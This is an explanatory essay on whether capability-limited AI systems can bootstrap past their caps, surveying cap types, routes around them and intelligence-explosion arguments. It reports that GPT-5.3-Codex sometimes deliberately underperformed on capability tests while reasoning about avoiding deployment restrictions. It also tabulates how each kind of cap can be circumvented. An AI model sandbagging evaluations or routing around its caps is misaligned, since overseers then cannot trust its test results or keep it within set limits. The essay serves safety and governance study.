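# Can a Capability-Limited AI System Improve Itself Past Its Limit?

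## What is a bounded AI system, and what would it mean for one to pass its bound?

A bounded AI system has an upper limit on its abilities that someone can justify and that is low enough to rule out catastrophic effects. Developers or governments would bound a system with a capability cap, which limits either what the system can do or some input, such as training compute, that should in turn limit what it can do. Several AI safety proposals depend on bounded systems, in the hope that they could do valuable work in medicine, engineering or even safety research while people learn how to handle stronger machines.

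AI systems now help build AI systems, which makes the hope less secure. A capped system might raise itself far above its cap, or help people raise it that far. The worry goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s idea of an "intelligence explosion," in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

The question came up in practice on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) describes it as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, and engineers used it to adapt the software the model works within. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI sets at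 the level of a high-performing mid-career research engineer. This finding rested on two tests. One asked the model to reproduce real code changes in a large internal repository, graded by hidden tests. The other asked it to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor on the code changes and slightly worse on the diagnoses.

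The two documents are consistent, because a model can speed up parts of its own development without being able to replace the engineers. But if the team let the model keep rewriting the surrounding software after the tests, and each rewrite made it somewhat better at the next, the February finding would at some point no longer apply to the system in use, and it is not obvious who would notice.

### The model and the system around it

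A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text with an automatic process that repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes the resulting programs as more "grown" than "written". Developers choose the data and the computing power, but they learn what the model can do mostly by testing it afterwards. People were still finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release.

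The base model is the trained network on its own, which takes in text and outputs text. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that can pursue a task over many steps, by adding a scaffold (many engineers say "harness"). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists the parts of a scaffold: standing instructions, tool definitions, memory, libraries of skills, control code and rules for when to stop. All of these are ordinary text and code that both people and the agent can read and edit.

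A cap therefore has to specify what it covers. Mateusz Bagiński (2025), in *Bounded AI might be viable*, distinguishes a model's properties from those of the "joint system" it sits in. A scaffold can expand what the model can do, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and blocks certain behavior can shrink it. Both can happen at once, for different abilities. The effects that matter come from the joint system, so a test of the bare model may badly understate them. Chen and colleagues cite controlled studies of AI systems that search for new algorithms, in which success depended heavily on scaffold choices, such as how to split the budget between many shallow attempts and a few deep ones, and how to handle failed runs. In one system, better search software took the place of a larger model. They conclude that much apparent self-improvement by models is improvement of the scaffold. That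 is a reason to doubt that models are growing smarter by themselves, but not much reassurance about caps, because a better scaffold still makes the whole system more capable.

### Four kinds of cap

Limits on AI systems come in at least four kinds, and each leaves a different gap.

A cap on training inputs usually limits the computing power used to train a model, and sometimes the data. Proposed compute limits are the best-known example. A regulator can count the computation before anyone knows what the model can do. However, the ability that a given amount of training computation produces changes as training methods improve and as developers use more computation to run models after training.

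A cap on measured ability is instead defined by test results. OpenAI's "High" threshold is an example, although it triggers safeguards more than it sets a ceiling. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex while treating it as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Such a cap is only as reliable as its tests, and tests become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that by September 2026 the company had replaced both tests it had used in February to rule out High self-improvement. Models were close to the limit of what the code-change test could measure, and some of the diagnosis problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. One of the new tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent, which OpenAI still places below its indicative threshold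 for High. A model may also score below its true ability. The testing organization Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, and recorded cases where its reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on deployment.

A cap on domain or knowledge confines a system to a subject. Bagiński imagines a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates, knows the relevant chemistry and can design experiments, but has no good model of human psychology and doesn't know enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. On this view, training for drug research need not cover politics or society at all. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) pictures advanced AI as a collection of services that each deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler would limit the system's task rather than its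 knowledge. His example is a translator that improves as it learns more about psychology, history and geophysics, but still only translates. If Drexler is right, capping knowledge makes a system less useful without making it safer. However, this depends on the system staying on its task. If it strayed, missing knowledge would still limit what it could do.

The last kind restricts the system at run time by limiting how long it may work, how much computation it may use, and which tools and networks it may reach. For example, OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in an isolated container with network access off by default. Such limits are as easy to lift as to impose. Users told OpenAI that they understood the risks and wanted to choose the level of access themselves, and it now lets them decide which sites the agent may visit for each project.

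### Proposals that depend on a cap

In 2023 Conjecture, an AI company, proposed Cognitive Emulation, an approach to building "predictably boundable systems" in place of ever more general ones. The company used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone understanding why, and wanted developers to keep it small and track where it sits. The systems would reason by steps that people recognize, without copying the brain's neurons, so that one of them would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Because the designers would understand the parts, they could keep the whole system within a roughly human range of ability, which existing laws and institutions have long experience handling. Conjecture's later retrospective, *2 Years*, describes the method as breaking cognitive tasks into simple building blocks, which hybrids of language models and ordinary software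 perform and combine into more complex work.

Conjecture conceded that this was a slower path to general AI and no defense against malicious users. In a footnote, it added that it was not claiming human-like minds would stay safe through a hundred thousand years of recursive self-improvement, only that people know the range in which human thinking works tolerably well. The argument for the cap is therefore about systems that stay in that range. Yet Conjecture also wanted to use these systems to greatly speed up alignment research, which overlaps with AI research in general.

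Bagiński generalizes the idea to a space with one dimension for every ability an AI system could have. Some combinations of abilities make catastrophe possible, and others are enough to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence. He hypothesizes that there is a region where systems are useful enough without being dangerous, which he calls the Goldilocks Zone. Systems in it would be strong in some abilities and weak in others. If developers cannot be sure that a system lies inside the zone, he also requires that people be able to notice harmful effects and interrupt them in time. He excludes dangerous domains that nobody understands well. One example is the automation of alignment research, apart from subtasks that people can reliably check. He is stricter than Conjecture on this point.

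Bagiński's evidence that such profiles are achievable dates from early 2025. Models then had large gaps in ability. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally. Putting a model to serious use also took a lot of human labor. Bagiński doubted that either would last, and he was right about the labor. In a test that OpenAI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was given a goal but no expert hints, and it produced a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The version it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, but adapting the attack to the public version took only another 12 hours. Unplanned gaps are a poor basis for a cap, so developers would have to create gaps on purpose.

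In an earlier, related proposal called Tool AI, Holden Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that an AI system should calculate and recommend while a human decides whether to act.

In one of his examples, Bagiński lists software engineering as a required ability for a software-engineering agent and self-improvement as a forbidden one. These are hard to separate because the agent's scaffold is itself software. An agent that can restructure a stranger's program can also restructure its own, which OpenAI's engineers found useful. In this domain the permitted and forbidden work require the same ability, so the cap has to be a rule about which files the agent may touch. Bagiński's proposed safety measure is such a rule, under which the agent "is not allowed to improve upon itself".

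Bagiński leaves open how likely a system well inside the zone is to cross its upper edge. He names internal causes, such as self-modification or ordinary learning, and external ones, such as a change in context that makes the old limits no longer apply, or modification by humans. The Codex case involved both kinds, since humans used the system to modify itself. Bagiński defines an unbounded system as one for which nobody can justify a safe upper limit, so new evidence that the tests were poor is enough to make a system unbounded, even if the system hasn't changed.

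### Improvement, recursion and the absence of a limit

Writers often confuse three claims about self-improvement. The weakest is that a system takes part in improving itself, its tools or its successor, meaning a new model that it helps to design or train. GPT-5.3-Codex fits this description. Any claim of improvement needs a measure, such as a test suite or a human judge.

A stronger claim is that the improvement is recursive, meaning that each gain makes the system better at achieving the next. Evidence for this would be a model that repairs later training runs better because of what it repaired earlier. Fixing a bug in its own training run would not be enough. OpenAI wrote of a "powerful acceleration" of its teams, which could happen with or without recursion.

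The strongest claim is that improvement continues without limit, but recursion alone does not guarantee this. If one round of work adds ten points to a score and every later round adds half as much as the round before, the total gain never reaches twenty points. Each gain may well help produce the next, but the remaining gains get harder faster than that help grows. For this reason, Chen and colleagues insist that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims.

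The word "self" in these claims can also mislead. Drexler describes recursive improvement as something the whole research and development process does, in which "stable systems build stable systems" and no single agent has to rewrite itself. On this view, capping every finished product would not stop the process from improving.

Chen and colleagues instead distinguish systems mainly by how success is measured. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external standard, so the process converges and people can evaluate it. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves, and nothing external constrains it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers concern the bounded kind. Chen and colleagues use "bounded" differently from Bagiński, because the point at which improvement against a fixed standard stops can be well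 above human ability. They note that where a program can check the results, automated discovery already produces algorithms that outperform those of experts. A system could therefore leave the Goldilocks Zone while remaining within bounded self-refinement.

### Overshooting a cap and passing it

Whether exceeding the cap is a small overshoot or a real failure depends on the margin between the level the cap permits and the level at which catastrophe becomes possible, not on a fixed percentage. Suppose a reworked scaffold lifts a model from just below the level of a mid-career research engineer to just above it. That is an overshoot, and new safeguards may be due, but most of the reasoning behind the cap still applies. If the same system came to do the work of an entire research laboratory, that reasoning would no longer apply and the cap would have failed, provided that the system also performed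 at the higher level on fresh tasks and not only on those it had practiced.

A system bootstraps past its cap only if it also reaches the higher level mainly through its own work. Its contribution is measured against what the same people would have achieved in the same time without it. If a laboratory buys ten times the computing power and trains a stronger model, the laboratory has removed the cap, not the system. It also isn't bootstrapping when testers discover an ability the system had from the start, though the danger may be the same.

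If a limit caps only inputs, a system can gain the capabilities the cap was meant to prevent without anyone breaking the rule. For example, a rule might permit a certain amount of training compute because models trained with that amount cannot do some dangerous thing. A permitted model could then help find a better training method, and its successor, trained with the same amount of compute, could do the dangerous thing. An inspector who counted only compute would find nothing wrong. Inspecting the training process is not yet an alternative, because Chen and colleagues found essentially no technical work on how to demonstrate that a training loop is not improving itself past a threshold.

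## By what routes could a capped system become more capable?

There are at least six routes past a cap, including a better training method. Only one of these six changes the capped model's weights. The routes also differ in what remains after the work ends, which matters because further gains can't build on one that is lost.

### More computation per answer

The simplest change is to let a model work longer on each problem. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, the word fragment that is its unit of text. To do more computation on a problem, it has to produce more tokens, so it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back as input. Users can use a given number of tokens for one long attempt, which leaves room to notice mistakes and change course, or for many short attempts in parallel. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem, twenty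 independent tries give it about an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once. In practice, the tries are not independent because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and someone or something still has to pick out the right answer.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. In one case, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a trained verifier chose among them. With this method, the model outperformed one with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The method used about 200 times as much computation per answer.

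Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that this change improved performance as much as using roughly 10 times more compute would, with a range from 1 to 100 times. For Anthropic's Claude models, the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, each by a factor of about three. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

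Newer measurements track scores against the number of tokens used instead of converting them to training compute. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token limit on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million. At the lower limit, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. At the higher limit, they had the same chance on tasks that take about fourteen hours.

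Gains from extra computation varied widely across other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten times the usual compute budget on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points, although the test covered only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which grades medical answers, more than 600 times the usual budget added 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

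McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the larger budget added about 8 points when models received no feedback and about 15 when they learned whether each submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, so some of the measured gain is available only to users with a verifier.

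Thinking longer can make a capped system more capable without any training, so a cap on training inputs does not prevent it. It costs money on every task, and the benefit ends with the task unless somebody saves the output. A cap on measured ability fails if testers allowed the system fewer tokens than later users do. Such tests may be underestimating ability by a growing amount, because newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones. A cap on knowledge mostly holds, since thinking longer supplies few facts that the model never learned. A limit on computation at run time blocks this route directly.

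### Better scaffolds, tools and memory

A new scaffold changes the text and code around the model. Chen and colleagues found that such changes, unlike refined answers, accumulate indefinitely. Making these changes takes little computing power and mainly requires engineering work, some of which an agent can do itself.

Early estimates of the benefit were high. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a calendar and a search engine, outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, even though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. A scaffold called LATS, which explores many possible courses of action and returns to the promising ones,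 raised GPT-3.5's score on a programming test above that of GPT-4 with basic prompting, which implied a gain of more than 10. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per answer, so much of its benefit may come from longer thinking.

These figures come from tasks that suited each technique, so a twentyfold gain in arithmetic does not imply an equal gain in general ability. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other groups' papers and had little confidence in any single estimate.

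Comparisons from 2026 suggest that scaffolds have a more modest effect on ability. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the testing organization METR compared those two heavily engineered commercial scaffolds with its own simpler ones. It found no significant difference in the length of task, measured in human working time, that either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 could handle. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

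Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found a similar effect on cost in results from a public leaderboard of agents. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper, which they compare to two years of falling prices. Other scaffold changes made particular models worse.

The older studies compared scaffolded models with nearly bare ones, while the newer studies compare scaffolds with each other. Once an agent has basic tools and can see the results of its actions, further work on the scaffold seems to save money more than it extends ability. The savings still matter for a capped system, because one with a fixed token budget could use the tokens it saves on harder problems.

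Caps on training inputs do not cover a new scaffold, and tests run before it was added are weak evidence of what the system can do with it. Tools can also undo a cap on knowledge. Bagiński's laboratory assistant, which has no good model of human psychology, could look up the subject if its scaffold included a search engine. The effective barrier in this case is a limit on tools and network access at run time.

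### Further training on self-made data

Developers can make some of these gains permanent by training a model on the best of its own output. The improvement then stays in the weights, and every later copy has it.

In a 2022 experiment by Haluptzok and colleagues, a model wrote programming puzzles and tried to solve them. A Python interpreter rejected the wrong solutions, the model trained on the correct ones, and the cycle repeated. Davidson and colleagues calculated that the smallest model improved more than it would have with 22 times the training compute, while using only about 0.04 percent of its original training compute. This comparison favors the method, because the starting models had no special training in programming. In a separate test, a small model learned from a larger model's solutions. Its success rate rose from 7.5 percent to 38.2 percent when the interpreter had checked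 the solutions, but only to 21.5 percent when they were unchecked.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, took the method much further because the rules of each game settle who has won. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search looked ahead and found better ones. Training then taught the network to suggest those better moves without searching, which made the next search stronger. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, point out that AlphaZero reached superhuman play without any change to its design. They think a similar cycle may already be at work in language models, with long reasoning in place of the search. How far this cycle can go without a reliable verifier is much less certain.

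This route requires access to the weights, a supply of checked examples and computing power for training. It used to take very little compute. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often involve artificial practice tasks, had started to use as much compute as the initial stage, or more. A rule that counts all training compute would therefore catch a large effort of this kind, but a rule that counts only the initial stage would miss it. Small efforts might stay under the limit with either rule.

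Self-made data can also weaken a cap on knowledge, since a model with little training in programming can practice by running its code in an interpreter. A system without access to its own weights cannot train itself on this data, but its owners can train it on the outputs they have saved.

### Many copies working as an organization

A large organization of copies of a model may accomplish what no single copy could, even though running more copies doesn't make any of them more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues note that copies can exchange information much faster than employees can, so a central coordinator could deal with each copy directly instead of through layers of management. They argue that the group could go far beyond human level even if some barrier kept every individual system near it.

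So far the best evidence concerns copies that work in parallel on the same problem. AlphaCode, a 2022 programming system, generated many candidate programs and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. A model with 300 million weights and a million candidates per problem did better than a model with 9 billion weights and a thousand candidates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that matching the gain from this method through additional training would take more than 100 times the training compute. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among separate attempts worked best on self-contained questions and least well on tasks in which each step changes the working environment. Research and engineering mostly resemble the latter.

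Human organizations also gain from specialization, but there is little evidence on whether AI systems would. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's AI specialists are often one general model with different instructions. They leave open how much identical models can gain by dividing up the work. In a 2025 forecast included on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predict that developers will stop relying on prompts to divide the work and will train agents to cooperate instead.

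A capped system could become more capable by running as many copies that work together. The cost of computing grows with the number of copies, but their finished work, shared notes and procedures remain after they shut down, and a new group can use them. Caps on training inputs don't restrict this route. Neither do caps on measured ability, because tests of one copy reveal little about what ten thousand can do together. A run-time limit on each copy also leaves the route open, but a limit on their total computation restricts it. Narrow systems that each stay within a cap on knowledge could together cover everything the cap was meant to keep apart.

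### Design and training of a successor

A capped system does not have to change to build a successor, because the successor is a new model. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that this is the more direct way for AI to improve AI. Research and development consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything, so developers can automate them one at a time. The recursive improvement he describes therefore does not need an agent that rewrites itself.

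Drexler also gave a practical reason to avoid self-modification. Developers can pool the experience of many running copies, train an upgrade centrally and test it before release, which usually works better than letting each copy modify itself. In a later update, he pointed out that language models already write training data for language models.

Drexler found this picture reassuring, because people can supervise separate services more easily than one agent that keeps transforming itself. It is less reassuring for anyone who relies on a cap, because a ban on self-modification, such as the one Bagiński proposed for a software agent, permits everything Drexler describes.

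A capped model could be built only to design training algorithms. It might know nothing about biology or politics and score safely on every test. If a company uses one of its algorithms to train a successor on text from the whole internet, the successor benefits from the better algorithm but does not share the first model's ignorance, and nobody has yet tested it. The facts that justified the cap are still true of the first model, but they are almost no evidence about the successor. To keep the successor bounded, someone has to cap it separately or control how people use the first model's work.

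A full training run is usually the most expensive route. It requires data, chips and normally a company's consent, which gives people an obvious point at which to stop it. Genewein and colleagues add that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments.

### More hardware or money

Chips and money support the other five routes but add no ability by themselves. A system might earn money or take computing power without permission, but more probably its owners would use the revenue it generates to buy more chips. The benefit lasts as long as someone keeps the hardware running or has money left.

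Computing costs are also falling without any effort by the system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If that continues, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and about $15,000 in eight. Expense alone is therefore only a temporary limit. A developer who respects a cap on training compute can still spend freely on longer thinking and more copies, which is a problem for laws that count only training compute.

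### How far the gains multiply

Small gains from several of the six routes could combine into a large one. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) divides self-improvement into levels, including hardware, learning, code, goals and the number of AI systems, with around 30 sublevels in total. Turchin expected diminishing returns on each level, but thought gains on different levels could multiply one another. He concluded that an AI with general intelligence could reach at least "mild superintelligence" even if no gain made the next one easier.

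Suppose that longer thinking, a better scaffold, training on self-made data and an organization of copies each improve a system as much as a threefold increase in training compute would. If the four gains are independent, together they equal an 81-fold increase (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, four ordinary improvements would equal almost two years of progress by the whole industry.

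Real gains overlap, often because two techniques correct the same mistakes. Choosing the best of 100 answers helps very little once better training has made the first answer right. If overlap reduces each gain after the first to the square root of the one before, the four factors are about 3, 1.73, 1.32 and 1.15, which multiply to about 8 instead of 81. Techniques also compete for resources. Many scaffolds work by using more computation per answer, and with a fixed supply of chips, running twice as many copies halves the computation available to each.

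AlphaCode's developers added six techniques to a model one at a time. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, although three of the techniques slightly lowered the score. Davidson and colleagues put the combined compute-equivalent gain at about 6, which is no more than many single techniques achieved elsewhere in their review. They also examined Minerva, a model trained on carefully cleaned scientific text. On a test of school mathematics, this training produced a gain of 5, and taking the model's most common answer across several attempts raised the total only to 6.

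On a harder mathematics test, the same vote raised the estimate from 1,700 to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these numbers implausibly high and doubt that their formula fits such cases. Still, techniques can strengthen each other. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so improving the model can also increase the value of longer thinking. In most cases, four threefold gains will probably combine to give much less than an 81-fold gain, but no general rule keeps the total below 81.

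Turchin also noted that small gains take a lot of testing to confirm. A chess programmer told him that a new version expected to play 1 percent better must play more than 10,000 games against the old one before anyone can be confident of the difference. A system that relies on thirty small improvements has to run many such tests, and may have to repeat some when it combines the changes.

Genewein and colleagues also expect different lines of progress to reinforce each other. They describe four pathways beyond human-level AI: larger scale, new kinds of algorithm, groups of agents and recursive improvement. Recursive improvement can work through better designs, better data or a better division of labor, so it draws on several of the routes above. They also identify seven possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of good data, research that gets harder as a field matures, and the difficulty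 of evaluating systems that outperform people. They do not predict whether the pathways or the bottlenecks will have the greater effect. Their analysis starts from human-level AI, and a system capped well below that level may lack the skills that some of the pathways require.

No single kind of cap stops all six routes. Run-time limits stop the most, provided they cover every copy and nobody lifts them.

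| Route | Cap on training inputs | Cap on measured ability | Cap on domain or knowledge | Run-time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per answer | Fails: no training takes place | Fails if testers used a smaller budget | Mostly holds | Hold if they limit computation |
| Better scaffolds, tools and memory | Fails | Fails until someone retests the whole system | Fails if tools supply the missing knowledge | Hold for tools and networks, but an efficient scaffold gets more from a fixed budget |
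| Training on self-made data | Holds only if it counts later training, and may miss small runs | Fails until someone retests the new weights | May fail where a verifier allows practice | Stop the system, but not owners who train on its saved outputs |
| Many copies | Fails | Fails if testers examined one copy | Fails if narrow systems combine | Hold only if they cover all copies together |
| A successor | Fails if better methods get more from the permitted compute | Fails: the tests covered another model | Fails: developers choose new training data | Fail unless they also apply to the successor |
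| More hardware or money | Holds for training, but leaves other uses free | Fails if the money pays for another route | Holds unless the money buys new data or tools | Hold if they limit computation, but weaken if they limit only spending |

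## Is there a level of ability above which self-improvement no longer stalls?

Gains from different routes often overlap and shrink, so a capped system that works on itself may soon stop improving. Since the 1940s, however, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have suspected that this is true only of weak systems. They thought that improvement would stall below some level of ability, and that above it each gain would lead to the next. If such a level exists and can be found, a cap should be set safely below it.

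### Von Neumann's critical size

The idea of such a threshold comes from the study of machines that build machines. The mathematician John von Neumann observed that a factory seems to be more complicated than its products, so one would expect a machine to build only machines simpler than itself. Living things are an exception, since over time they have produced far more complex descendants. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, an account of his theory, describes him as looking for a threshold of complexity beyond which machines could reproduce without outside control and perhaps become more complex as they did so. He presented the theory in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, and Arthur Burks edited it after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

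Von Neumann never defined complexity exactly, but he had in mind "the potentiality to do things" more than the intricacy of the parts. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his central claim that there is "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, he thought, construction could become explosive if someone arranged it properly, with each machine building others more capable than itself.

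Von Neumann supported the claim with a design for a self-reproducing machine. It has three parts: a constructor, which can build any machine from a coded blueprint and loose parts; a copier, which duplicates blueprints without interpreting them; and a controller. The machine also carries a blueprint of all three. The controller has the copier duplicate this blueprint, then has the constructor follow one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases the new machine. Because the blueprint is copied as well as followed, it does not have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress.

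The same design can build something more complex than itself. If the blueprint also contains plans for an extra device, the offspring will have that device, and so will all its descendants. So complexity doesn't have to fall from one generation to the next, at least in a formal model with an unlimited supply of parts.

How simple a machine could be and still do this is a separate question. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a critic who considers the ability to build anything "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone, and Zhang and colleagues point to later self-reproducing loops that are far simpler because they give up that ability. The plans for the extra device also have to come from somewhere. If they come from random changes to the blueprint, the environment determines which changes survive, and the machine doesn't need to judge which ones are better. Von Neumann's threshold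 is about building things, and it applies to getting smarter only by analogy.

### Minds that go critical

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing considered the objection that a machine does only what people tell it to do. On this view, a machine responds to an idea someone puts into it and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared an idea entering a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. The disturbance the neutron causes dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "sub-critical" and produce on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive, while a few are "super-critical" and may develop a single idea into a whole theory. He considered animals definitely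 sub-critical, and asked whether anyone could make a super-critical machine.

The comparison shows how a threshold could be sharp even if ability rises smoothly. If each idea prompts 0.9 further ideas on average, one idea from outside leads to 10 in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). At 0.99 the total is 100, and at 1 or above it grows without limit.

Turing called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not a convincing argument. His evidence was his impression of other people's minds, and a mind can produce endless ideas without getting better at having them. But the analogy is relevant to capability limits, because a pile can become critical just by getting bigger, with no change in its material. If AI systems behave similarly, many copies of a sub-critical system might be super-critical together.

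Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in a 2008 essay on AI and global risk. In his example, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each fission led on average to 1.0006 further fissions, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died out. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system whose improvements each lead to slightly more than one further improvement could likewise behave quite differently from a system just below that point, even if the two looked almost the same. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports that Yudkowsky later distinguished three paths, "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", according to how much a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself.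 Growth models express a similar idea as a reproduction number, which compares how much a gain helps further research with how quickly further gains get harder.

Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the pile grew and could predict the layer at which it would become critical. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. A system could also cross the threshold, improve quickly for a while and then drop back below it as it uses up the easy improvements. The comparison with the pile is a good reason to expect little warning if a threshold exists, but it is not evidence that AI systems have one.

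### From Good's machine to Chalmers's premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it could therefore design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the next machine, and to the one after that.

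Good's definition compares the machine with individual people, but large organizations design AI systems. A machine could be better than every engineer at a company and still design worse systems than the company does, unless many copies of it worked together. His starting level is also far higher than the argument needs, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough. So even if the argument is sound, it identifies a level at which runaway improvement could begin, but not the lowest one, and a cap just below ultraintelligence would therefore offer no protection.

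In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the argument as numbered premises so that critics could say which one they reject. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that it will soon lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. The third is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers takes the first system that is more intelligent than its creator and calls the difference in intelligence δ. If every system in the series can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, enough steps will lead to AI++.

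That step from one system to the next depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail is a series in which the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5. Intelligence then levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

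Chalmers gives only weak evidence for the thesis. He observes that small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design, and compares Turing, who helped give the world the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This comparison within one species does not show that the pattern continues above the human level. The thesis also needs a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that match people's intuitions. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he still finds the thesis fairly plausible.

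Chalmers thinks the process could start with a system well below the human level, provided that it could design a better one and that its successors could do the same, but he is not sure that such a system is possible in practice. His argument also does not depend on general intelligence. He restates it for any ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, and suggests programming as an example. Other abilities then rise only to the extent that they are correlated with the first ability, or with the ability to build systems that have them.

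When the aim is to cap an AI's abilities, this restatement may matter more than the original argument, because only a limit on the self-amplifying ability itself could stop the process. Chalmers discussed capability-limited AI only briefly. He expected any intelligence explosion among such systems to be "correspondingly limited", but that does not follow from his analysis if the limit is on some other ability.

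### The programs that ran out of steam

For most of the history of AI, learning programs gave little reason to expect an explosion of any kind. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) says this experience led many researchers to speak of the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of believing that a machine could improve itself without limit. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, had listed self-improvement among seven topics to study. In 1958 John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program he hoped would lead to general learning, but it never did. Later systems either learned from experience within an area their designers had marked out, or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

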